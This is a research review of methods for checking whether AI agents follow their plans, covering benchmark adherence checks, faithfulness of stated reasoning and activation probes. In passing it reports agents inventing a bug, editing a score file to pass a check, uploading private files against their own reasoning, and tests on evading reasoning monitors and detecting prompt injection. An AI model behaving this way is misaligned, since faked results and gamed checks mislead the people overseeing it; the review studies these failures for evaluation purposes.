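They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on 204 WebArena tasks and 1,341 Mind2Web tasks. They also used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent fixes bugs in real software. They ran each condition three times.

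### Checking the order of the steps

Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based check of whether agents followed the plans in their prompts. It discards parts of the plan that call for no action and matches each remaining step to an action in the trajectory. A run passes only if every step has a match and the matches occur in the plan's order.

An agent can take actions that aren't in its plan and still pass. In one household run, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent passed even though it had to visit a second countertop to find the mug.

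The table shows the share of web runs that passed, by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark and model | All plans | Shortest plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 67.9% | 84.5% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 24.7% |
| WebArena, Qwen | 42.2% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |
| WebArena, Gemma | 61.4% | 76.1% | 65.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 32.5% |
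| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 44.6% | 73.3% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 36.1% | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | 28.2% | 70.1% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% | 11.3% |

(In their text, Oota and colleagues give 65.6% to 69.1% for WebArena, which does not match their own figures by model.)

Agents therefore often departed from their plans, especially long ones. But longer plans would fail this check more often even if agents never drifted, because one unmatched step fails the whole plan. If the shortest plans have three steps and every step has the same independent chance of a match, Gemma's 76.1% pass rate for those plans on WebArena implies a chance of about 91% per step. That predicts pass rates of 66% for plans of four or five steps and 55% for six or seven, close to the observed 65.9% and 53.9%. For this model, the decline is therefore not evidence that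 the plan loses influence as the run goes on.

On Mind2Web, the pass rate falls faster than this calculation predicts. For Gemma, it predicts 59% for four or five steps, but the observed rate is 24.8%. Drift could be the reason, but so could the benchmark, because its saved pages follow the route one person took and an agent that plans another route may be unable to carry it out. Longer plans also tend to be hierarchical. Gemma's sequential plans averaged 2.8 steps and passed in 69.8% of runs, while its hierarchical plans averaged 6.1 steps and passed in 22.6%.

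The check can also fail an agent for doing what its planning mode calls for. A sequential plan is meant to change as the agent learns more, but the check still requires every step of the original version. A search plan lists competing routes, and the check requires all of them even though an agent that succeeds on one has no reason to try the rest.

People find the judgement difficult too. Two annotators read 100 household runs and agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of 0.35. The program agreed with each annotator about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues did not check the program against people on web runs, where matching a step to a click may be harder or easier.

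*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the decisions that poker agents stated with the moves they then made. When a program extracted the decisions from free text, 22% to 26% of moves seemed to contradict them. When the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, the figure fell to 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, so most of the apparent gap came from the extraction. A web agent could likewise number its plan steps and include the relevant number with each action, so that no program would have to guess which step the action belongs to.

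### Does following the plan help?

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed. "Best single mode" is the mode that did best when the researchers used it for every task, so choosing it requires knowing the results.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Routed plan | Best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
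| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 33.8% | 40.4% | 57.7% (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma | 31.8% | 30.4% | 43.2% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 5.2% (search) |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | 5.1% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.7% (predefined) |
| Household, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Household, Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
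| Household, Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| Coding, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| Coding, Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| Coding, Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference on WebArena and slightly lowered success on Mind2Web for all three models. Compared with putting the plan in the prompt, routing it to a matching program raised success by 13 to 41 percentage points on household tasks and by 6 to 13 points on coding tasks. The web results were less consistent. Gemma gained 12.8 points on WebArena and 7.0 on Mind2Web, Qwen gained 6.6 on WebArena, and the other three differences were between −1.2 and +1.3 points.

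Oota and colleagues highlight a rise from 48% to 92% on household tasks, but the 92% comes from using search for every task. Search also gets several attempts, and on WebArena it ran nearly four plans per task for DeepSeek and Qwen. As a control, the researchers ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same kind of judge pick a run. The control scored 45.2% for DeepSeek and 38.6% for Qwen, well below search, so repetition alone probably does not explain the advantage. Like the tree search of Koh and colleagues, this search depends on resetting the site, so it is hard to use on live websites.

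The gains from routing do not prove that agents succeed more often when they stick to their plans. Oota and colleagues treat routed runs as faithful by construction, because the program issues the steps in the declared order. But the agent may not complete the steps it receives. On Mind2Web, agents with a predefined plan completed all the required steps in only 3% to 9% of runs, and agents with a hierarchical plan in less than 2%. For household and coding tasks, several prompts describe the step as a "hint" and tell the model to ignore it if the task requires something else. The matching programs also divide the work differently and often call the model more times, and either difference alone could raise success.

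### Forced dispatch

An agent can fail because it chose an unsuitable planning mode or because it carried out a suitable one badly. To separate these causes, Oota and colleagues used *forced dispatch*, in which every task runs in all four modes, whichever one the model would have chosen. Let mᵢₚ be 1 if mode p completes task i and 0 otherwise. For N tasks, the success rate of one mode and the share of tasks that at least one mode completes are

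S(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢₚ

ceiling = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ mᵢₚ

If the chosen mode fails and another succeeds, the choice may have been the problem. If all four fail, the cause must be something they share, such as the model, its tools or the website.

| Benchmark and model | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search | At least one mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% | 73.6% |
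| WebArena, Qwen | 36.4% | 31.5% | 39.5% | 57.7% | 69.3% |
| WebArena, Gemma | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.8% | 30.6% | 57.8% |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 3.6% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | 14.7% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 28.2% |

On WebArena, running search three times on each task did as well as trying all four modes. At least one of the three attempts succeeded on 74.4% of tasks for DeepSeek and 69.3% for Qwen. Choosing the best mode for each task would seem to raise DeepSeek's success from 58.0% to 73.6%, but trying four modes also gives the agent four chances to succeed by luck.

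That control favors search, because three attempts involve about 12 runs through the site, while the four modes together involve about seven. With two attempts at search, or about eight runs, DeepSeek completed 69.5% of tasks and Qwen completed 66.5%. For a similar number of runs, trying different modes therefore completes only three or four percentage points more tasks than repeating the best mode, a difference of six to eight tasks, so a single success in another mode is weak evidence that the agent chose the wrong one.

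The models also chose poorly. Oota and colleagues compared each model's choices with the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. On WebArena, DeepSeek's own choices gave 46.0% success and the shuffled ones 47.7%. For Qwen, the figures were 40.4% and 42.9%. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark they tested, the difference could be due to chance. They did not run this test for Gemma on WebArena, the only one of the twelve combinations in which the model's own choices did better than any one mode alone.

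Forced dispatch tests how a plan is organised, but a decomposition can be incoherent in any mode. If all four programs wrote a jacket plan with no step for the size, all four would fail, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that planning was not the problem. Testing the plan's content requires keeping the mode fixed and changing the subgoals, as Aghzal and colleagues did when they supplied human plans.

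Judging plans by their content has not worked well either. Oota and colleagues had a language model score household plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the runs. The scores barely predicted which tasks the agent would complete, with correlations of at most 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for the generic program averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. The result therefore shows more about the judge than about whether good plans matter.

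### When a departure from the plan is a fault

An agent that leaves its plan may have drifted, or it may have noticed something useful. *WebUncertainty* (2026) notes that a pop-up can make a plan written in advance obsolete. In the WebDART system of Yang, Hou and colleagues, an agent that planned to visit every page of a list can switch to sorting the posts by number of comments and reading only the first 30. This is better than the original plan, but a check that the agent followed its planned steps in order would count it as a failure.

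Following a plan can also hurt an agent's performance. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues studied 21,120 runs by programming agents under eight variations of a plan. They found that a poor plan lowered performance more than having no plan. A measure that rewards agents for sticking to the plan would give some of those poor runs high scores.

Evaluators have begun to allow for changes to an agent's plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a language-model judge that checks whether the agent explained a change of plan and then generally followed the new version. Oota and colleagues' separate measure of plan adherence similarly judges an agent that openly revises its plan against only the current version.

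A departure from the plan is justified if the new course still achieves the original task. The agent's explanation is not enough, because an agent can also explain a bad decision. A reviewer can apply the classical test of a plan from the current page onwards, checking whether each remaining step can be carried out and whether the steps together meet every requirement. The reviewer should use only what the agent could have known at that point. They should judge the new course against the task because the original plan may be faulty. For example, if the plan left out the size, an agent that selects size M anyway has improved on the plan.

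The table applies this rule to an agent whose plan was to filter jackets by size M and price, check for delivery by Friday, and pay.

| What the agent writes | What it does | Still meets the task? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The price filter is broken, so I'll sort by price and stay under 80 euros." | Sorts by price, checks the size and date, and pays 75 euros | Yes | Justified departure |
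| Nothing | The same | Yes | Harmless, but the plan no longer describes the run |
| "The filters are broken, so I'll buy the cheapest jacket." | Buys the cheapest jacket without checking the size or date | Not ensured | The new plan is incoherent |
| "This one has better reviews, so I'll take it." | Pays 95 euros | No | Probably context drift |
| Nothing | Pays 95 euros | No | Drift, a misread price or a wrong click |

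A faulty departure from the plan is easier to diagnose when the agent states its revision. In the third row, the agent leaves requirements out of its new plan, so the decomposition failed during replanning. In the last row, the agent states no revision, so the reviewer needs one of the input changes from the previous section to identify the cause.

When an agent has to change its plan, the reviewer also has to check that it follows through. *DynaRev* (2026) tested five models on web tasks in which the user changes the goal during the run. Some agents responded correctly at once but still violated the new constraint by the end. In one case, the agent worked out that a cheaper option was now eligible but then chose a more expensive one. A reviewer who checked only the agent's immediate response to the new goal would miss both failures.

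### Whether stated reasons drive the action

An agent's actions may match its plan perfectly without being caused by it. A stated plan or reason is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the action. Suppose the agent writes "filter by price" and then does so. It may have used the plan, or it may filter by price on every shopping site and have written down what it was going to do anyway.

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested how plans influence agents by changing the plans. The agents handled customer-service requests and office tasks using tools rather than a browser. At certain points, an agent could usefully read either of two records first. The researchers gave it a plan that put record A first, a nearly identical plan that put record B first, or no plan.

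With GPT-5.6 Luna on retail tasks, the agent read A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The agent followed its plan closely, so swapping the priority changed the result by almost 91 percentage points. Removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6 points, which understates the plan's influence because the agent usually read A first even without a plan. Across six combinations of model and task type, swapping A for B changed the choice by 67 to 99 points, while removing the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24.

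The agent's default could depend on something as superficial as list order. In a separate test on retail tasks, Luna, working without a plan, read A first in 96.7% of runs, but never did so when the records were listed in reverse order. A test that only deletes the plan would have shown almost no effect with one order and a complete reversal with the other.

A plan could strongly influence one action without helping with the whole task. Across 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, and none of the differences on customer-service tasks was clearly distinguishable from chance. The plans came from the researchers, with help from language models, so an agent following them does not show that a plan it writes for itself explains its behaviour.

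*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tests how reasoning affects action by altering the reasoning just before a choice. The test used 400 choices between two actions in household tasks. When given a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model chose the wrong action in 81.75% of cases. After training in comparing better and worse actions, it did so in 28.25%. The trained model chose correctly 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% with none, so it rarely needed to write down its reasons to make the right choice.

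*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt for one decision with partial reasoning from another, in 396 combinations. The substituted reasoning substantially affected which action the model preferred, but the effect weakened as the model's preference for one action grew stronger. Written reasoning may therefore reveal more about close decisions than about those the model would make anyway.

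Sometimes a model needs its written reasoning to work out the current situation. In one test in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents handled files whose status, locked or unlocked, changed once before the decision. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted on the outdated status in 17 pairs of cases and on the current status in 4. With its own reasoning, it acted on the outdated status in 4 pairs and on the current status in 37. If a web agent relies on its reasoning in the same way, a program that drops this text could make it act on an outdated price or basket.

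Agents can also reason correctly and then act differently. Wang found that poker agents nearly always made the move they had decided on, but their decisions did not always follow from their reasoning. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a different weakness in phone agents, which have to turn a decision into a tap on the right part of the screen. It compared the action implied by each agent's reasoning with both the correct action and the one the agent took. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong action was more common than wrong reasoning followed by a correct action.

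The method may exaggerate this gap. A model infers which action the reasoning implies, but it also has the screen as input. If the reasoning is vague, the model may infer the right action from the screen and credit it to the agent.

Many mismatches involve more than tapping the wrong place. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) examined 108 mismatches and found the wrong type of action in 61.1% and the wrong target in 37.0%. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a GPT-4.1 agent noted that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would violate privacy, then started the upload. Poor grounding cannot explain this, because the agent carried out the action it had argued against. The element accuracy that Shahnovsky and Dror report would not detect such a case if the agent announced the upload before performing it.

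More capable models may not produce reasoning that is easier to use for detecting problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's monitorability, or how well others can detect problems by reading its reasoning, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

### What a written plan can show

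A step missing from the written plan is good evidence that the agent left it out when decomposing the task. If the agent never writes down the delivery date, doesn't check it and buys a jacket that arrives on Monday, the most likely cause is a decomposition fault, though the agent may have meant to check the date without saying so.

A complete plan is less informative when the run fails. It shows that the agent could state every requirement at the start, which makes a faulty top-level decomposition unlikely, but it does not show whether the agent later drifted, clicked the wrong element or misread a page. Even if every action matches the plan, the agent may not have used it.

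A researcher can test whether the agent uses its plan by making the plan disagree with the task. Suppose the task sets a limit of 80 euros for a jacket, the shop has suitable ones at 55, 70 and 95 euros, and the agent normally buys the one at 70. The researcher changes the limit to 60 euros in the plan only, then continues the run from that point several times. If the agent buys the jacket at 55 euros, the plan is guiding its choice. If it still buys the one at 70, it is following the task or its habits, and the plan is a poor predictor of its behaviour. Deleting the limit from the plan would be a weaker test, because the agent could buy the 70-euro jacket whether or not it uses the plan.

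## Reading plans from a model's internal activations

A written plan can match every action an agent takes without having caused any of them, so some researchers look for the plan inside the model. When a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The activations determine which token the model writes next. If the agent in the jacket example is about to filter by price, its activations may already represent that step.

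### Decoding a plan and showing that the model uses it

A plan inside a model would be a representation of a future step or subgoal that exists before the step and helps cause it. Finding one requires two kinds of experiment.

*Decoding* tests whether the activations contain the information. Researchers record the activations h at some point in many runs, note what the agent did afterwards, and train a probe on these examples. The simplest probe computes

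p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are numbers learned from the examples and σ turns the result into a probability. If a probe can tell from the activations at step 3 of a new run that the agent will filter by price at step 5, the information was already there at step 3.

*Intervention* tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change the activations so that they represent a different step, let the model continue, and see whether it takes that step. Since any large change can disrupt a model, they need a comparison:

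E = P(a | activations edited towards step a) − P(a | random edit of the same size)

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses this kind of control. It edits the activations along the direction a probe found and compares the effect on the agent's action with the effect of an equally large edit along a random direction.

A model's activations can hold information that its output barely reflects. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether agent models could tell whether their last action had taken effect. It measured this by AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In phone tasks where the record claimed success, the open models' own scores reached only 0.51 to 0.61, while probes on their activations reached 0.74 to 0.79. Across all phone tasks, a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.59, so the probes were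 not just picking up obvious words. The probes were perfect on a simulated web shop, but the text there made failures easy to spot.

A probe may also predict failure by recognising hard tasks rather than detecting that a run is going wrong. To guard against this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests probes on tasks absent from their training and compares runs of the same task. It also compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) probes for an agent's upcoming need to compress or recall its history. It compares the probes with the surface text and claims only that the activations predict the need, not that they cause the action.

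### Detecting an added task

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used activations to detect *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a text the model processes for a user. They recorded the activations at the last token after the model had read only the user's task, and again after it had also read a retrieved text. A linear probe used the difference between these activations to distinguish clean texts from those with an inserted instruction. Its AUC was at least 0.99 for each of six models, even on types of attack absent from its training data.

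In one test, the same question appeared in both kinds of text, as an instruction to the model in one and as a natural part of the passage in the other. Probes on early layers did little better than guessing, but those on later layers still reached about 0.99, so they were not simply reacting to a change of topic.

The "task drift" that Abdelnabi and colleagues detect is different from context drift. Their signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the inserted task, so it indicates that the model registered another instruction, not that its behaviour changed. This is useful in security as an early warning. But an agent can drift without receiving any new instruction, for example by buying a 95-euro jacket because it has better reviews. The experiment also covered only a single retrieved text, not a run of many steps.

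Later probes have followed agents over several steps, though often to predict failure rather than to read plans. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses such probes to stop runs early when they are likely to fail. On WebShop, a simulated shop, the probe's AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe became informative only after the second round. A prediction of failure does not show whether the agent lost track of the price limit, never planned to check delivery, or had a hard task. By the third round, the log may also contain a visible mistake.

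### Planned words

The clearest evidence of planning inside language models comes from rhyming poems. To end a line with a rhyme that makes sense, a model has to choose the earlier words to fit it. In about half the poems they examined, researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku found candidate rhymes in its activations at the line break, before the second line began. When they inserted a different word into the activations at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler methods to change rhymes and answers to questions in many other models.

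Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a more general method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, their *Jacobian lens* finds the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Researchers can then read which words are active and swap one for another. For example, the lens showed "fight" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was starting a line that it would end with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned word had also influenced the word before it.

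The method also works for unstated steps in reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. After a swap from "spider" to "ant", it answers 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The same research shows that an accurate probe can mislead, because information can be readable in a model's activations without affecting its output. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, its activations contained "Spanish" whether it had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the first two answers, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A web agent's activations could likewise contain the limit of 80 euros while the agent buys a jacket for 95.

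In another test, Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probes for unspoken concepts and split each into a part that matched the lens directions and a remainder. The matching part made up only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer to 28%, and to only 6% when the matching part was held fixed. Most of what a probe reads may therefore have little effect on the answer.

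The researchers also applied the lens to records of agents at work. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to invent one. The word "fake" was active as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text hinted at deception. That word reveals something about the agent's intention, but a single word cannot express a sequence such as "filter by price, check the date, then pay". The lens may also show only part of a long plan. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were active at once.

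### Subgoals in code and moves in a grid

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for subgoals directly. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and stopped it just before it began one of them. They recorded the output of 122 *attention heads*, the components that fetch information from earlier text, and inserted it into a separate run in which the model had to describe the operation taking place.

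About 60% of the descriptions matched the next subgoal at the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% did three tokens before the code for that subgoal. The model wrote code for the subgoal in up to 96% of cases when the researchers inserted the same output into a program in another language. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones, so these figures may be somewhat high.

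The model appeared to reread the task, compare it with the code so far and work out what remained, rather than carry the subgoal forward from token to token. When the researchers made a larger set of 250 heads read a different task list, the model switched to the next subgoal on that list about 94% of the time. They also replaced the signal these heads use to search the list with one from a run further along. The model then skipped ahead to the predicted subgoal in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for the same number of random heads.

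These results are the strongest so far for subgoals, but the prompt had already divided the task into steps. When the researchers used the same heads to describe the unstated rule behind a set of examples, they succeeded only 36.2% of the time on average. A web agent usually has to find its own subgoals, so reading those subgoals from its activations may be closer to this harder case.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a GPT-OSS-20B agent that acted step by step to reach a goal square in a grid. They used a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. From activations recorded after the agent's written reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66.49% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. It rarely got longer sequences right. At best,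 it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, using activations from before the reasoning.

Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline. Paths through a grid often continue in the same direction, so a probe could beat random guessing by decoding only the goal's rough location. Similarly, a probe on a web agent could appear to decode a plan when it has only learned the usual order of shopping steps (search, filter, open, pay).

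Changing the agent's activations was harder than reading them. The edits affected its moves only when the researchers applied them to all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

Arghal and colleagues also decoded the agent's internal map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so those failures may have come from a false belief about the grid rather than from losing track of the goal. But the decoded map is not a reliable guide to any single move, because only 82.5% of all moves were right on it, slightly fewer than on the real grid (about 87%).

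*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) found traces of subgoals in a small model trained on grid-world behaviour without subgoal labels. Probe accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network.

| Research | What the researchers read | Acting agent? | Several steps? | Websites? | Did changing activations change behaviour? |
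|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | An added instruction | No | No | No | Prediction only |
| *Doomed from the Start* | Eventual failure | Yes | Yes | Simulated shop | Prediction only |
| *Claim Laundering* | Whether the last action worked | Yes | One at a time | Simulated shop | Prediction only |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Planned words and unspoken concepts | In some examples | Short chains of reasoning | No | Yes |
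| Sen Sharma and colleagues | The next coding subgoal | No | Two to four subgoals | No | Yes |
| Arghal and colleagues | The next moves and a map | Yes | Up to ten moves | No | Only with edits to all layers |

No one appears to have decoded a sequence of subgoals from an agent on a website and then changed it.

### The part of the plan outside the model

Even a perfect reading of the activations might not recover the whole plan. Normally only text carries over from one call to the next, and the model recomputes its activations from that text. The coding results suggest that the model does something similar within a single call, working out the next subgoal by rereading the task.

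Part of the plan may be missing from the model's activations. For example, the executor that Aghzal and colleagues tested receives only the current subgoal, so its activations cannot show that the full plan lacks a delivery check. The website can also store part of the plan. Once the agent has set a price filter, it can keep choosing jackets within the price limit without representing that limit internally.

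A researcher has to record the activations together with the exact input to each call and the state of the program. If the agent revises its written plan at step 6, a matching change in the activations at step 7 may show only that the model has read the new text. The activations are informative when they differ from the text, for example when the notes still list a delivery check but the model is no longer preparing to make one.

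### What a method would have to do

The definition of an internal plan and the problems with existing probes suggest five conditions for reading an agent's plans.

| Condition | How to test it | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| It recovers subgoals and their order | Include plans with missing and misordered steps | The next subgoal in code, or a few moves in a grid |
| It predicts actions before they occur | Compare it with a model that sees only the text and with a guess based on the usual order | Coding subgoals three tokens ahead |
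| Changing the representation changes behaviour as expected | Insert a subgoal and compare the effect with a random edit | Coding subgoals and rhymes |
| It tracks revisions across separate model calls | Break a filter on the page and see whether the old subgoal gives way to a new one | None |
| It separates a lost goal from a known goal that is outweighed | Restore the goal in one test and weaken its competitor in another | None, though the grid experiment tries to identify false beliefs |

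The last condition is especially hard to meet. If the 80-euro limit is missing from the activations, restoring it should make the agent reject the 95-euro jacket. If the limit is present but outweighed by better reviews, weakening the representation of the reviews should have the same effect. The readout alone can't show which explanation is correct, because the limit could be present but unused, as "Spanish" was when the model continued the passage.

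One could also ask the agent what it plans to do. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) sets out questions for household agents about where they are, what they are holding and what the next subgoal is, and covers 644 situations. An agent that names the right subgoal but does something else has not completely lost track of it. However, asking may remind the agent of the goal, whereas reading its activations would not.

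### A test with two planted faults

A fair test needs runs in which the researchers caused the failure themselves, so they know what went wrong. It could use the jacket task on a copy of an online shop, with a model whose activations they can record and edit. The agent would write only actions, without a plan or reasoning. The researchers would train the probe on other shopping tasks, using the agent's later actions as labels.

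They would then compare three sets of 100 runs:

- In the sound runs, the agent has learned from examples to check the size, price and delivery date before paying.
- For the bad subgoal, a second copy of the model learns from the same number of examples, but in these the agent checks delivery only after paying. The task still asks for delivery by Friday.
- For drift, the sound agent first applies the price limit, then receives a history full of pages about better-rated, more expensive jackets. The researchers add pages until changing the limit from 80 to 100 euros hardly affects whether it buys the jacket at 95. This is the Δ comparison from the section on sequential decisions, so they can confirm the drift without using the probe.

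A working method should give these readings:

| Runs | Price limit at the start | Price limit just before payment | Delivery check planned before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Present | Present | Yes |
| Bad subgoal | Present | Present | No, from the start |
| Drift | Present | Absent if lost, present if outweighed | Yes |

The researchers would then edit the activations. In the runs with the bad subgoal, inserting "check delivery" should make the agent look up the date before it pays. In the drift runs, they would restore the limit if it was missing, or weaken the representation of the better reviews if the limit was still there. Each edit has to work better than a random edit of the same size. As in the test of failure labels, 100 runs per version are enough to detect an effect of about 20 percentage points.

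The worst result for the method would be for a probe to indicate a planned delivery check in the runs with the bad subgoal. The agent does not make that check before paying in those runs, so the probe would be picking up the word "Friday" from the task instead of the plan. The method would also fail if a language model given only the text and actions could identify both faults as early and accurately as the probe.

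If the edits had no more effect than random ones, the researchers could not claim to have found a representation that guides the agent. The agent could still have a plan, though. In the grid experiment, editing single layers failed, but editing all layers worked.

### Whether checked plans would be enough

One objection is that reading activations is unnecessary if the program makes the agent write down its subgoals and checks each one. Before allowing payment, the program could compare the size, price and delivery date with the task. This would stop the agent from buying either the 95-euro jacket or the one that arrives on Monday, whatever was happening inside the model. It would also work with models whose activations outside researchers cannot see.

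A program that checks the agent's work covers only the requirements on its list. If the agent writes the list and leaves out the delivery date, the program won't check it. If a person writes the list, that person has done part of the decomposition. Some subgoals, such as choosing a suitable jacket, also need a judge, which can be wrong. A failed check shows which requirement the agent missed but not why.

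An agent can also pass a check by cheating. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. A check of the score alone would have missed this. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed in the false values, though write-protecting the file would have prevented the edit without reading any activations.

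For now, the objection is stronger for ordinary web tasks, because programs can already compare a price with a limit, while no probe has passed a test like the one above. Reading activations could still help explain failures that these program checks catch and find requirements that nobody thought to check.
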